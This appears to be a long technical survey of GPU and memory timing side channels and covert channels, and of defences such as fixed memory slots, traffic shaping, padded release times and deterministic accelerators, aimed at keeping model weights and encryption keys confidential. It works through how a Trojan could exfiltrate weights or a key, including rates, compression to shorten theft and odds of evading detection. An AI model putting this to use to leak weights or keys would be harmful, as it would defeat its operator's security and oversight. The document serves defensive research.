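Large models often run on several GPUs, which exchange data over fast direct links that NVIDIA calls NVLink. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) studied these links on two older GPUs, the P100 and V100. By creating congestion on the link, a Trojan on one GPU sent about 70 kilobits per second to a program on another, with an error rate just under 5%. A spy could also identify which of 18 applications, including deep-learning models, was running, and which 3D character a program was drawing. The F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms, were up to 98% and 92% respectively.

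*NVBleed* also found a leak between virtual machines on Google's cloud, in which the spy read performance counters that included the other customer's traffic. Because this leak did not involve timing, it is a storage channel, and a specification can cover it by including the counters in the observation function.

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature (MIG) divides a GPU into up to seven partitions, each with its own cores, memory and part of the L2 cache. NVIDIA's documents describe this as a protection against cache attacks. In *Behind Bars* (2026), Gu, Levine and colleagues confirmed that one partition cannot push another's data out of the cache. But they also found that a memory barrier, which makes earlier memory operations finish before later ones start, slightly slows certain reads in other partitions. On the H100, launching a GPU kernel triggers a barrier, so a spy in another partition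 can see the pattern of launches.

This pattern differs between models, and Gu and colleagues used it to identify which of 20 language models was running, with an F1 score of 94%. For one small model producing outputs of 30 to 100 tokens, they determined the exact number of output tokens 97.4% of the time. This works only if the server handles one prompt at a time. Used as a covert channel, the barriers carried up to 1.57 kilobits per second.

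The barriers also show how a proof could rest on a false assumption. The time-protection theorem for seL4 assumes that the time an outer cache takes to supply an address depends only on addresses that compete for the same space. MIG's cache violates this assumption even though its partitions never share space. NVIDIA's description of the partitions gives no reason to expect this.

MIG also leaves some hardware undivided. *Veiled Pathways*, by Miao, Zhang and colleagues, reports that the partitions share the bandwidth of the PCIe link to the host, and that this sharing is enough for both covert and side channels.

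Without partitions, a GPU normally runs programs in turns. Kim, Lim and colleagues, in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, found that a turn can end before its maximum length, and that a program can estimate the length of another program's turns from the interruptions to its own work. They used these estimates to identify which of 20 neural-network architectures another program was training, with an average F1 score of 94%. The score fell to 50% in the worst case, when the number of other programs varied. This leak happens at a switch between programs, so fixed-length turns, like the padded switches in seL4, should remove it.

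A defence against Rowhammer attacks creates another channel. In these attacks, a program reads one row of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. To prevent this, many recent memory chips count how often programs open rows in each bank, and pause to refresh the data when the count gets too high. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Not so Refreshing*, showed that programs with data in the same bank share this counter, so one can learn about the other from the pauses.

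On consumer GPUs, their covert channel carried more than 50 kilobytes per second per bank, and they could also identify applications and the objects a program was drawing. They did not test the type of memory used in data-centre GPUs, but the current standard for that memory includes the same feature. Since each counter belongs to one bank, giving tenants separate banks should keep their counts separate.

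The fastest of these channels is inside the GPU's cores. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs use the same cores at once, and they share the load/store units, which handle each core's memory accesses. *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (Han and Talbot, 2026) reports a covert channel through these units that reached 44 megabits per second on an H100, with an error rate below 1%.

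Han and Talbot also recovered a full 128-bit key from an encryption program on the GPU. They timed the program directly under clean conditions, so the result does not show that a co-tenant could recover the key. The leak came from table lookups at addresses that depended on the key, which the constant-time policy forbids.

The table compares what these attacks revealed.

| Work | What the tenants share | What a spy learned | Fastest covert channel, per second |
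|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Host memory controller | Activity, output length, some refusals | 20 to 50 bits |
| *NVBleed* | Links between GPUs | Application, some inputs | 70 kilobits |
| Gu and colleagues | A GPU with separate partitions | Which language model ran, input and output length | 1.57 kilobits |
| Kim and colleagues | A GPU, in turns | Model architecture, websites visited | Not reported |
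| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | Banks of graphics memory | Application, some inputs | 400 kilobits for each bank |
| Han and Talbot | Cores of one GPU | Encryption key, by timing the program directly | 44 megabits |

None of the attacks recovered weights. Contention reveals when and how heavily a program uses shared hardware, but a dense model of a given shape uses it in much the same way whatever its weights are. A mixture-of-experts model is less protected because its weights affect which parts of memory it reads.

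Trojans are a greater danger. At 44 megabits per second, a Trojan could leak the 16-bit weights of a 70-billion-parameter model in about seven hours. It would need a receiving program on the same GPU cores, so an operator can block this channel by never sharing a GPU with another customer through MPS.

### Fixed time slots at the memory controller

Some defences aim to remove the leak completely. *Timing channel protection for a shared memory controller* (Wang, Ferraiuolo and Suh, 2014) presents a controller that eliminates interference between security domains by serving one domain at a time in turns of fixed length. The suggested turn is 96 nanoseconds, but a domain cannot start new requests in the last 65 nanoseconds because they might run into the next domain's turn.

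In *Avoiding Information Leakage in the Memory Controller with Fixed Service Policies* (2015), Shafiee, Gundu and colleagues reduced this waste by overlapping the requests of different domains. Their controller sends exactly one request for each domain in every round, using a dummy if the domain has no request waiting. Every domain then places the same load on the memory whatever it is doing, so one domain can't learn anything about another from its own delays.

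The requests have to be far enough apart that they never collide. Suppose data transfers start every l cycles. In the memory that Shafiee and colleagues simulated, the controller must send two commands before each transfer, 22 and 11 cycles ahead for a read and 16 and 5 cycles ahead for a write. It can send only one command per cycle. These four numbers differ by 5, 6, 11 and 17, so two commands collide if any of these differences is a multiple of l.

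A transfer and the pause after it take six cycles, so l must be at least 6. It can't be 6, because 6 is one of the differences, but 7 works. With eight domains, each gets a slot every 56 cycles. A transfer takes four cycles, so the memory bus carries data for at most four cycles in every seven, or 57% of the time.

In simulations, total throughput was 27% lower than with an unprotected controller in the best case, where each domain had its own group of memory chips. If all domains may use all chips, l rises to 43 and the bus carries data only 9% of the time, or 27% with a better schedule. Unused slots are also lost, so if eight domains share the memory and only one is busy, the busy domain still gets only an eighth of the slots.

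### Disguising memory traffic

Traffic shaping lets tenants use spare bandwidth. DAGguise adds a circuit, the shaper, between the protected program and the memory controller. The shaper sends requests in a fixed public pattern. Whenever the pattern calls for a request, the shaper sends one of the program's if a suitable one is waiting, and a fake one otherwise.

Suppose the pattern is to send each request 100 cycles after the previous reply. If the memory replies in 50 cycles, requests go out at cycles 0, 150 and 300, whatever the program is doing. If other tenants are busy and replies take 80 cycles, requests go out at cycles 0, 180 and 360. The protected program therefore uses less bandwidth when other tenants need more, but its requests never depend on its secrets.

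An earlier scheme, Camouflage, fixed how often each length of gap between requests occurs but not the order of the gaps. The order could therefore still leak information, such as whether a 200-cycle gap came before or after a 400-cycle one. DAGguise's pattern also fixes the order of the gaps and the bank each request uses.

To state the guarantee, write R(a, v) for the replies that an attacker receives, including their timing, when the attacker sends requests a and the victim's program makes requests v. For all a, v and v′,

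R(a, v) = R(a, v′).

This is noninterference with time in the observation function. Deutsch and colleagues proved it by induction over clock cycles, using a solver to show that if an attacker cannot tell two victims apart during any six cycles, it cannot do so in the seventh either. They modeled a simple controller that serves requests in order and takes two cycles for each. The proof supports the design of the shaper but does not cover a real memory controller.

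In simulations with two cores, DAGguise made the whole system 10% slower than an unprotected one, but 6% faster than one using fixed slots. The slowdown fell mostly on the protected program. Eight shapers would take up only 0.037 square millimetres of a chip.

DAGguise does not hide when a program finishes, and Song and colleagues used similar information to estimate output lengths. To hide this on a weight server, the shaper would have to keep sending fake requests between prompts. Page-table walks come from the IOMMU rather than the program, so a shaper or slot schedule would also have to assign each walk to the tenant that caused it. Otherwise, the walks would bypass the protection.

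*Understanding and Mitigating Covert Channel and Side Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that the pauses that protect against Rowhammer also create timing channels in main memory, and that neither DAGguise nor Camouflage closes them in its present form. Designers could adapt both to stop the side channels.

The evaluations of fixed slots and DAGguise simulated CPU programs. Neither evaluation tested a GPU that moves many gigabytes per second, which the lost bandwidth could slow down much more.

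### Exclusive machines

An operator can avoid contention between tenants by giving the weight server a whole machine. With no co-tenant, nobody outside the server can measure contention inside it. This needs no new hardware and no proof about a memory controller, but the operator must make sure the scheduler never places another customer on the machine.

Partial separation also helps. Shafiee and colleagues point out that tenants with separate memory channels share no memory hardware, which removes timing channels through memory. The tenants may still share other hardware, such as a PCIe switch.

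Giving each tenant its own machine can leave capacity unused. Gu and colleagues note that GPUs are expensive and that providers share them to keep them busy. A small model may leave most of a machine idle, but a large model leaves much less idle because it can fill several GPUs by itself. Gu and colleagues expect services with many users to be less likely to divide up their GPUs.

Programs inside the server can still contend with each other. A Trojan in the model domain could use the shared memory controller to signal to the front domain, which receives the prompts. The operator could move the front domain to a separate machine, connected to the model's machine only by a network. The front domain would then have access only to the model's outputs and their arrival times.

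## Fixed release times and limits on the remaining leakage

A server can hide the model's running time from a remote client by holding every answer until a fixed time, much as seL4 pads a domain switch.

### Deadlines that do not depend on the weights

Suppose a request arrives at time a and the server allows D seconds for it. D depends only on public facts, such as the length of the prompt and the maximum length of the answer. If the model finishes at time f(W) when its weights are W, the server sends the answer at

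max(a + D, f(W)).

As long as the model meets every deadline, the release time is always a + D. Two sets of weights that give the same text then look the same to the client, even if one takes twice as long, so noninterference holds even when the observation function includes arrival times. The proof needs only an upper limit on the running time, not a model of the accelerator. If the model misses a deadline, the client sees f(W), the real finishing time.

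D has to include time spent waiting behind other requests. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) demonstrated this with a different secret, namely whether another customer had recently sent a certain text. Servers often keep intermediate results for recent prompts and reuse them if the same text comes again. On an otherwise idle server, skipping the work for 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests waiting in the queue finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. An attacker could detect this from its own queued requests, even if the server disguised the timing of the answer that reused the stored results.

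On a weight server, a model that exits early would likewise let the next job start sooner. A rule such as "send each answer 100 milliseconds after the model starts work on it" would therefore leak information about the previous job's timing, because the start depends on when that job finished. The server has to count the delay from the request's arrival.

Sun and Xiao show that a single server can, in principle, hide skipped work completely. The server simulates the schedule it would have followed without skipping anything and sends each answer at the simulated time. This requires exact timers and a fixed upper limit on the length of each step. Every step that might contain skipped work has to last the full limit, so the slowdown grows with running time, no matter how rarely the server skips work.

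Random delays are a poor substitute for fixed release times. Sun and Xiao found that random noise of 20 milliseconds barely affected their attack. Making the attack nearly useless on an idle server took average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per answer, 9 to 16 times the timing difference the delays were meant to hide.

### Bucketing

If the worst case is much slower than the usual one, a single deadline wastes a lot of time. The server can instead have k permitted release times and send each answer at the next one after the answer is ready. For any given text, the client can then see at most k different arrival times, so timing reveals at most

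log₂ k bits per answer.

If each answer is released at one of k fixed times, its timing can leak at most log₂ k bits, so four release times allow at most 2 bits per answer. After n answers there are at most kⁿ possible timing sequences, so the total is at most n log₂ k bits. This holds even for a Trojan that deliberately chooses its running time, because the bound depends only on how many sequences the client could see.

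This method is called bucketing, and Köpf and Dürmuth (2009) introduced it in *A Provably Secure and Efficient Countermeasure against Timing Attacks*. They combined it with blinding, which scrambles each message with a random number before the program decrypts it. The attacker then can't influence the running time through its choice of message, and the order of the arrival times carries no information about the key. Only the number of answers in each bucket matters. Each of the k counts lies between 0 and n, so there are at most (n + 1)ᵏ possible results, and the leak is at most

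k log₂(n + 1) bits.

With three buckets and 153 answers, this gives a bound of 22 bits, compared with 242 from the general formula. Köpf and Smith (2010), in *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks*, tightened the bound further by using the fact that the counts have to add up to the number of answers. In this example, that leaves 11,935 possible results, or about 14 bits.

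Bucketing doesn't protect a language model in this way, because the client chooses the prompts and the server can't scramble them without changing the answers. Even with only two release times, a Trojan could answer the i-th request early if the i-th bit of the weights is 0 and late if it is 1, so a million answers would reveal a million bits.

Even without a Trojan, an attacker who knows the program's public inputs can learn more than one bucketed time reveals. In an example from *Quantitative Mitigation of Timing Side Channels* (2019), bucketing leaves only two running times for ten groups of secrets. An attacker who does not know the public input can therefore sort the secrets into only two classes, but one who knows it can see how the running time changes with the input and still tell most of the ten groups apart.

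### Predictive mitigation for token-by-token output

Most chat services send each token as soon as it is ready, or in small batches. *Whisper Leak* (2025) explains that the timing and size of the network traffic then depend on how the model works internally. One answer can therefore produce hundreds of timing signals.

Predictive mitigation, which Askarov, Zhang and Myers proposed in 2010, suits such streams. The server predicts when each output will be ready, using only public information, and holds early outputs until the predicted time. If an output is late, the server switches to a slower schedule.

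Suppose a model usually needs 20 milliseconds per token and never more than 100. The server starts by sending a token every 25 milliseconds. When a token isn't ready on time, the server doubles the interval to 50 milliseconds, and after another failure to 100. A client who knows this rule can predict every arrival time except when the failures will happen. If there are M predicted times and at most F failures, each failure can happen at any of the M times or not at all, so the leak is at most

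F log₂(M + 1) bits.

Here F is 2, because every token is ready on time once the interval reaches 100 milliseconds. A 500-token answer can therefore leak at most 18 bits. If the server never shortens the interval again, a year of continuous output, with about 1.26 billion predicted times, can leak at most about 60 bits. Serving a thousand clients at once with a shared interval adds about 20 bits.

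The method also works without a known worst case. If the first interval is q and each failure doubles it, F failures take at least (2ᶠ − 1)q seconds. Within a time T, F is therefore at most log₂(T/q + 1), and the leak is at most

[log₂(T/q + 1)]² bits.

Predictive mitigation is known for this bound on the leak, which grows only with the square of the logarithm of the running time. With q at 25 milliseconds, the bound is about 900 bits after a year. It reaches 256 bits, the size of an encryption key, after 27 minutes, but by then the Trojan would have caused 16 failures and the server would be sending one token every 27 minutes.

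The drawback is that one slow token slows down everything after it. *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* (2015) points out that real workloads are hard to predict, and that the method also delays outputs whose timing is harmless. On a busy server, a long prompt from another customer could cause a failure. The operator could reset the interval to 25 milliseconds every day, but each reset allows two more failures. Daily resets would raise the bound in the example from 60 bits a year to about 16,000.

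The table compares several rules for a 500-token answer from the same model.

| Release rule | Most that timing can reveal | Usual wait for the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Each token as soon as it is ready | No useful limit | 10 s |
| One token every 100 ms | 0 bits | 50 s |
| A 1-second wait, then one token every 25 ms | 0 bits, unless the model falls behind | 13.5 s |
| The whole answer at 12.5, 25, 37.5 or 50 s | 2 bits | 12.5 s, with nothing to read before then |
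| Predictive mitigation, starting at 25 ms | 18 bits | 12.5 s, or up to 50 s after failures |
| Each token 25, 50, 75 or 100 ms after the last | 1,000 bits | 12.5 s |

Bucketing every token separately leaks by far the most of the controlled rules, because its 2 bits apply to each of 500 tokens. Waiting one second at the start looks like the best compromise. Finished tokens build up during the wait, so the model can stall for about a second without the client noticing. A Trojan could still deliberately cause a longer stall, so the server needs a rule for that case, such as switching to predictive mitigation.

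*Mirage* (2026), a defence against attacks on stored prompts, delays only the first token, holding it until at least the 97th percentile of the time an uncached prompt would take. This would not protect weights, because early exit and speculative decoding affect the gaps between later tokens, which *Mirage* leaves unchanged.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) applies the same counting argument to text. If the server may return only answers from a set S, each answer carries at most log₂ |S| bits. In the paper's experiments, only about 2% of tokens could have more than one value once the prompt and random seed were fixed. That is ten tokens in a 500-token answer, or 10 bits if each has two possible values. If an operator checked the text this strictly but bucketed each token separately, the timing channel's 1,000-bit limit would be a hundred times higher than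 the text's.

### A terabyte of weights and a 256-bit key

Whether a given leak matters depends on the size of the secret. One terabyte of weights is 8 × 10¹² bits. At 20 bits per second, the rate at which Song and colleagues sent data between two GPUs without errors, a Trojan would need

8 × 10¹² / 20 = 4 × 10¹¹ seconds,

or about 12,700 years. But a large service runs many copies of the same model, and a Trojan on each server could send a different part of the weights. Ten thousand such channels would need 4 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 463 days.

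A thief can also compress the weights first. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model to about a sixteenth of its 16-bit size, then repaired the damage with further training. Its accuracy on a standard knowledge test fell by only 1.6%. Ordinary compression has to leave a model that runs efficiently, but a thief can accept a slow repair afterwards. The researchers think a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink by a factor of 160, but they base that estimate on the errors in its compressed weights, not on tests of a repaired model.

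| Secret | One channel at 20 bits per second | 10,000 channels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 TB of weights | 12,700 years | 463 days |
| The same weights, compressed 16 times | 790 years | 29 days |
| A 256-bit key | 13 seconds | 0.05 seconds |

Compression also makes the thief much less likely to be caught, by shortening the theft. Brown and colleagues assume that the operator has the same chance p of detecting the theft each day, so a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. If p is 1%, a 463-day theft succeeds about 1% of the time, and a 29-day theft about 75%.

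The key is a much easier target than the weights. A thief who has already copied the server's encrypted weights needs only the 256-bit key, which a single channel can send in 13 seconds. That leaves almost no time to detect the leak.

The operator has to add up the leaks from the whole fleet, not just limit the leak from each server, and compare the total with the size of the keys as well as the weights. Five servers that each leak at most 60 bits a year could together reveal a 256-bit key.

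Suppose 10,000 servers share a key that the operator replaces every day, along with the encrypted file. To keep at least 128 bits of each key unknown, the servers can leak at most 128 bits a day in total, or an average of one bit per server every 78 days. Giving each server its own key and its own encrypted copy would raise the limit to 128 bits per server per day, but a Trojan leaking 20 bits per second would reach that limit in under seven seconds. Limiting channels to a slow rate may protect weights for years, but it doesn't protect a key that a Trojan can read, so the operator has to keep the key somewhere the Trojan can't read it, such as separate hardware that decrypts data but never reveals the key.

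### Why a measured rate is not a limit

A channel's capacity is the highest rate any sender and receiver could achieve, so an experiment with a few encodings gives only a lower bound.

The figure of 20 bits per second is a good example. In the same experiments, Song and colleagues also sent data at 50 bits per second with 0.5% errors. A Trojan could even use 100 bits per second, despite the 9% error rate, by adding redundancy to correct the errors. If the errors are random, the best possible code would still deliver

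100 × (1 − H(0.09)) ≈ 56 bits per second,

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). At that rate, ten thousand channels would need about 165 days for the terabyte instead of 463.

The limit is higher still, because the receiving program was the bottleneck, not the memory controller. The Trojan's bursts slowed the receiver from about 800 measurements per second to about 340. That left 17 measurements for each bit at 20 bits per second, but only three at 100. A receiver that measured faster might read more bits per second. The Trojan also used only two signals, writing to many pages or pausing, and it could use other channels at the same time.

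An upper bound on leakage has to come from a rule that the system enforces, such as a fixed set of release times. Fixed release times limit only what the remote client sees. A co-tenant can still time the memory traffic that produced the tokens, even if the server holds the finished tokens until their release time, so that channel needs its own limit, such as fixed time slots at the memory controller.

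## Writing accelerator timing into a weight-confidentiality specification

Each defence so far protects against one observer or covers one part of the machine. To combine them, a weight-confidentiality specification needs a single statement that includes time and applies to every observer.

### A candidate theorem

The specification could state that if two sets of weights have the same shape and give the same released outputs, every observer sees the same events at the same times for both.

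To make this exact, let W and W′ be two sets of weights of the same shape. Let e be everything else that affects a run: the clients and their prompts, any co-tenants' programs, the starting state of the hardware, and the random numbers that the model uses to pick tokens. Write out(W, e) for the tokens that the server releases, in order but without their times, and view(o, W, e) for the list of time-stamped events that observer o sees. Then for all W, W′, e and o,

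if out(W, e) = out(W′, e), then view(o, W, e) = view(o, W′, e).

The shape covers the number of layers, the size of each matrix and the number format. All of these affect speed, and the theorem treats them as public. If the operator also makes the positions of zero weights public, they become part of the shape.

What counts as an event depends on the observer. A remote client sees a token arrive, a co-tenant sees one of its own memory accesses finish, and a technician with a probe reads the power draw. Event times are in seconds rather than clock cycles because the weights can affect the clock speed.

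Since e is the same in both runs, nothing in it may depend on the weights. An operator can easily meet this requirement for the random numbers, but it is harder to meet for physical conditions such as temperature, because the accelerator's heat depends partly on the weights.

It is safer to apply the condition throughout the answer than to compare only whole answers. For every n, if the first n tokens agree, each observer must see the same events up to the release of the nth token. Those events then depend only on public facts and the tokens released by that time. If the condition compared only whole answers, a server that always finishes an answer once it has started could satisfy it even if the arrival time of the first token depended on what the last token will be.

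The table shows how three sets of weights might answer the same prompt.

| Weights | Tokens released | Release times |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Paris", end marker | 25 ms, 50 ms |
| B | "Paris", end marker | 25 ms, 60 ms |
| C | "Paris", "France", end marker | 25 ms, 50 ms, 75 ms |

A and B violate the theorem because the same text arrives at different times. A and C do not violate it, because their first tokens are the same and arrive at the same time, and C's answer ends later only because it is longer.

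### Why timing may depend on the output

If timing could not depend on the output, the server would have to hold every answer for as long as the longest possible one would take. At 25 milliseconds per token and a limit of 4,000 tokens, a one-word reply would take 100 seconds. The delay would protect nothing, because a client who has the text can count the tokens.

The theorem does not limit what the output text reveals. A Trojan that writes the weights into its answers produces different outputs for different weights, so the theorem does not restrict the timing of those outputs either. The operator needs a separate limit on the text, such as a check that the model could have produced it from the prompt. If an attacker may have replaced the server's program, the theorem has to hold for every program that could run in its place.

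A co-tenant never sees the text of an answer, but the theorem as written allows it to learn the answer's length, since the length follows from the released tokens. That may be acceptable if the weights are the only secret and the co-tenant could send the same prompts as a client. If customers' conversations are secret too, `out` has to return nothing for the co-tenant, because Song and colleagues estimated the lengths of another customer's answers from memory contention.

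### Seven obligations

The theorem is too large to prove in one piece, but it splits into obligations for different parts of the server.

| Part | What has to hold | What can support it today |
|---|---|---|
| GPU kernel code | Branches and addresses reveal nothing about the weights beyond the released tokens | Proof is possible for dense models, but only down to PTX |
| Host processor | Timing reveals only what a leakage contract lists | Proof for small open cores; an assumed contract for Intel and Arm chips |
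| Accelerator | Timing reveals only what a leakage contract lists | Tests only, since nobody has published a contract |
| Operating system | One domain's activity does not affect another's timing | A general theorem, but seL4's own proof is unfinished and excludes DMA |
| Memory sharing | A co-tenant's delays do not depend on the weights | Proof for a simple model of a controller; an exclusive machine in practice |
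| Release schedule | Tokens leave at times that depend only on public facts and earlier tokens | Proof, given a tested limit on the running time |
| Power and clock | The weights do not affect the clock speed or anything an outsider can measure | Tests for a fixed clock; physical protection for power draw and emissions |

The accelerator has the weakest support, but proofs about some observers don't require knowing how it behaves. If outputs are released at fixed times, a proof about what clients see needs only an upper limit on the running time, even if the GPU code branches on the weights.

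On a closed GPU, that limit has to come from measurement, so it could be wrong. But a wrong limit does less damage than a wrong leakage contract, because the operator can see every missed deadline and count it against a budget. If a clause in the contract is false, information can leak for years without anyone noticing.

Similarly, the memory-sharing obligation does not apply when the machine has no co-tenants. The accelerator's detailed timing matters mainly when the server sends each token as soon as it is ready, or when the machine has co-tenants.

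### Leaving timing to a hardware argument

One option is to leave time out of the theorem, as the seL4 researchers did in 2013, and argue separately that the remaining channels are too slow or too hard to use. This requires nothing from the chip's manufacturer, and the theorem stays true when the hardware changes. The argument can be strong for weights, because a slow channel may need centuries to carry a terabyte.

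The weakness of a written argument is that nothing forces it to be complete. It took a failed proof about the processor for Lau and colleagues to discover that interrupt registers could leak secrets. A written argument that omitted those registers would have seemed just as convincing.

The GPU's manufacturer would have to supply part of the argument for a weight server. NVIDIA's nearest equivalent is its documentation on confidential computing, a way of protecting data while a processor is using it. The customer's program runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area that the machine's owner cannot read. Before sending any secrets, the customer can ask the hardware for signed evidence of its identity and firmware, a step called attestation.

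*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists the threats the design covers as software attacks, cryptographic attacks, replaying old data or reinstalling old software, and basic physical attacks such as recording the traffic between processor and GPU. It lists sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service as not covered. Timing, power draw and memory contention appear on neither list.

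The white paper's short section on side channels deals with a different problem. Servers contain a small management computer that lets technicians control the machine remotely, and an attacker could use it to get in. In confidential mode, the GPU blocks this computer from customer data and lets it see only general information about the card's health. The GPU also turns off its performance counters, which record details of how a program uses the hardware, although they remain available in a separate mode for developers.

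Switching off the counters would not stop Song and colleagues' attack, which uses the GPU's built-in timer instead.

Other parts of NVIDIA's design do help with timing. Confidential mode assigns whole GPUs to a single virtual machine, so no other customer's program can run on the same GPU. This rules out some very fast channels. Wang and Oswald's survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) lists an attack that sent 24 megabytes per second between two programs on one GPU. At that rate, a Trojan could send the 16-bit weights of a 70-billion-parameter model in under two hours.

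Encryption hides the data the GPU sends but not the timing of the transfers. To move data between the protected virtual machine and the GPU, the system usually encrypts it and places it in a bounce buffer, an area of host memory outside the protected region. Other programs that read the buffer find only encrypted data, but the transfer still uses the host's memory controller, so it can delay other customers' memory accesses.

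### What outsiders could establish about the H100

Confidential computing also adds the cloud provider to the earlier list of observers. If the owner of the weights rents a machine, the provider controls the host software and can record when encrypted messages pass between the processor and the GPU, even if no other customer uses the machine.

In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues investigated what such a provider could learn from an H100. NVIDIA has not published detailed specifications, so the researchers modified the open-source parts of its driver to record messages and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. They identified six paths along which data moves between the virtual machine and the GPU.

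They first checked which of the GPU's control registers the host could still read. Their program made about 4.2 million reads across the whole register space. With confidential mode on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. NVIDIA has not documented what most of these registers do, so the researchers could not tell whether they reveal anything important.

The path for management commands encrypts the commands but leaves most of the accompanying information readable. A provider can therefore follow each command's progress and may be able to reorder or repeat commands.

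Gu and colleagues found a timing channel in a path for memory transfers. They recorded 4,394 transfers over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, because most of it went to the fixed work of setting up the transfer. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took much longer, so the duration reveals something about the size even though the contents are encrypted. The researchers recommend making all transfers take the same time or adding noise.

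None of this reveals weights directly, but if a mixture-of-experts model keeps some experts in host memory, the provider might see which ones the GPU fetches.

The most important path for a weight server carries user data, GPU code and the weights. NVIDIA has not released the source code of the software that controls this path. Gu and colleagues could only describe how the path ought to work, and they marked its confidentiality and integrity as unknown.

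The study shows that outside researchers can find leaks where a closed GPU exchanges messages with the host, which the manufacturer can then fix. But outside researchers cannot show that no leaks remain, and recording these messages reveals little about how long a tensor core takes to multiply particular numbers.

### Assuming a contract for the accelerator

Another option is to include accelerator timing in the theorem, along with a requirement K that the chip must meet. The theorem is then that if the accelerator satisfies K, every observer sees the same time-stamped events whenever the released outputs agree. The table lists four clauses that K might contain and compares them with measurements from earlier sections.

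| Clause | Evidence from current chips |
|---|---|
| A matrix instruction takes the same time for all values | False for Intel's AMX after an idle period; conflicting for NVIDIA's A100 |
| The clock speed does not depend on the data | False when a chip reaches its power cap, but an operator can fix the clock |
| The duration of a memory access may depend on addresses and other traffic, but not on the stored values | Consistent with the contention attacks described earlier, but not proved |
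| One partition of a GPU does not affect another's timing | False for memory barriers on the H100 |

With these clauses, the theorem could be correct but still useless for a particular chip. A proof that assumes every multiplication takes the same time gives no guarantee on hardware that skips zeros. But a named clause has an advantage over a general argument, because anyone with the chip can test it, and a single counterexample shows which assumption failed.

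When a clause is false, the specification can assume less and declare more information public. For example, K could allow a multiplication to reveal how many of its products are zero. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, so the count from multiplying it by one vector would reveal at most about 24 bits.

This leak grows when an attacker can choose the inputs. If only one position in the input vector is nonzero, the attacker can learn from the time how many weights in the matching column are nonzero. With other inputs, the attacker can distinguish the weights within a layer, as Dizani and colleagues did when they found which of 64 weights were zero. A cautious specification would therefore declare the positions of all zero weights public.

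As with leakage contracts for CPUs, a GPU kernel proved safe under K would be safe on every accelerator whose manufacturer keeps that promise. No such promise exists yet, as NVIDIA's reply to Asher and colleagues showed. For now, only tests support K, but a manufacturer could prove parts of it from its own chip designs, probably starting with the matrix unit, which is simpler than a whole GPU.

### Removing the channel by design

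The remaining option is to build the server so that the secret cannot affect what an observer sees. Exclusive machines already do this for co-tenants, and fixed release times do it for clients. A more radical step is to choose an accelerator whose timing the compiler sets before the program runs.

On a GPU, the hardware decides during the run which threads to execute next and which memory request to serve first. *Think Fast* (Abts et al., 2020) describes the first version of a chip that works differently, Groq's tensor streaming processor. The chip has no caches and no arbiters, the circuits that choose between competing requests. Its compiler works out in advance which clock cycle each instruction will run in and where each piece of data will be at that moment.

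A simplified schedule might look like this:

1. In cycle 100, a memory unit sends a row of weights towards the multiplier.
2. In cycle 105, the multiplier takes the row and multiplies it by an input.
3. In cycle 130, another unit takes the result.

These steps happen in the same cycles whatever the weights are. If the schedule places event n in cycle S(n) and the chip's clock runs at a fixed frequency f, the event happens at time

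S(n) / f

for every W. As long as S depends only on public facts, the accelerator's part of the candidate theorem follows immediately.

This design also makes some timing faults easier to notice. No part of the chip waits for a signal that a result is ready, so if the multiplier finished a cycle early or late, the next unit would take the wrong data and the program would probably give wrong answers. On a GPU, a multiplier that skips zeros can still produce correct answers, so ordinary tests would not detect the leak.

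The compiler must produce the schedule without using the weights, because deterministic timing can still depend on a secret. For example, a loop that counts up to a secret number is deterministic, but its running time depends on that number. Similarly, a compiler that uses the weights might leave out multiplications by zero, and the length of the schedule would then depend on how many weights are zero. An operator could avoid this by compiling the program with placeholder weights and loading the real ones afterwards. A verifier could also check that compiling with two different sets of weights produces identical instructions.

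Models whose computation depends on the data are also difficult to run on a fixed schedule. The schedule for a mixture-of-experts layer has to reserve time for whichever experts the router might choose, which loses some of the saving from running only a few. Early exit saves no time if the schedule always includes the skipped layers. The host still decides when to stop generating tokens, which the theorem permits because the end of the answer is part of the output.

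Memory capacity is a practical limit. The first chip has 220 MiB, so a 70-billion-parameter model with eight-bit weights needs at least 304 chips, and a terabyte of weights needs more than 4,300. In *A Software-defined Tensor Streaming Multiprocessor for Large-scale Machine Learning* (2022), Abts and colleagues extended compile-time scheduling to the links between chips. They designed the network for up to 10,440 processors with over two terabytes of total memory. Scheduling the links in advance avoids contention between messages, which would make their arrival times unpredictable.

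Both papers present determinism as a way to get fast and predictable performance. Neither proves that timing is independent of the weights, and the chip's power draw still depends on the data. But someone would have to verify only that the chip follows its schedule and that the schedule does not depend on the weights, which is a much simpler claim than K.

Three changes to a working server show how the options differ in practice.

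| Change | Timing left out of the theorem | Contract assumed | Channel removed by design |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer adds early exit to the model | The proof still passes | The proof about GPU kernels fails | Fixed release times hide the change from clients |
| A scheduler places another customer on the machine | The proof still passes | The proof fails unless K covers contention | The server breaks a stated condition, which software can check |
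| A firmware update makes the matrix unit skip zeros | The proof still passes | The proof still passes, but K is now false | Clients see no difference; a compile-time schedule would probably fail |

Leaving timing out is the weakest of the three options for a server that changes often, because nothing would alert anyone to these changes. A contract catches mistakes in software but depends on the manufacturer for the hardware. Removing the channel depends least on a chip's undocumented behaviour, but it either slows responses or uses spare capacity.

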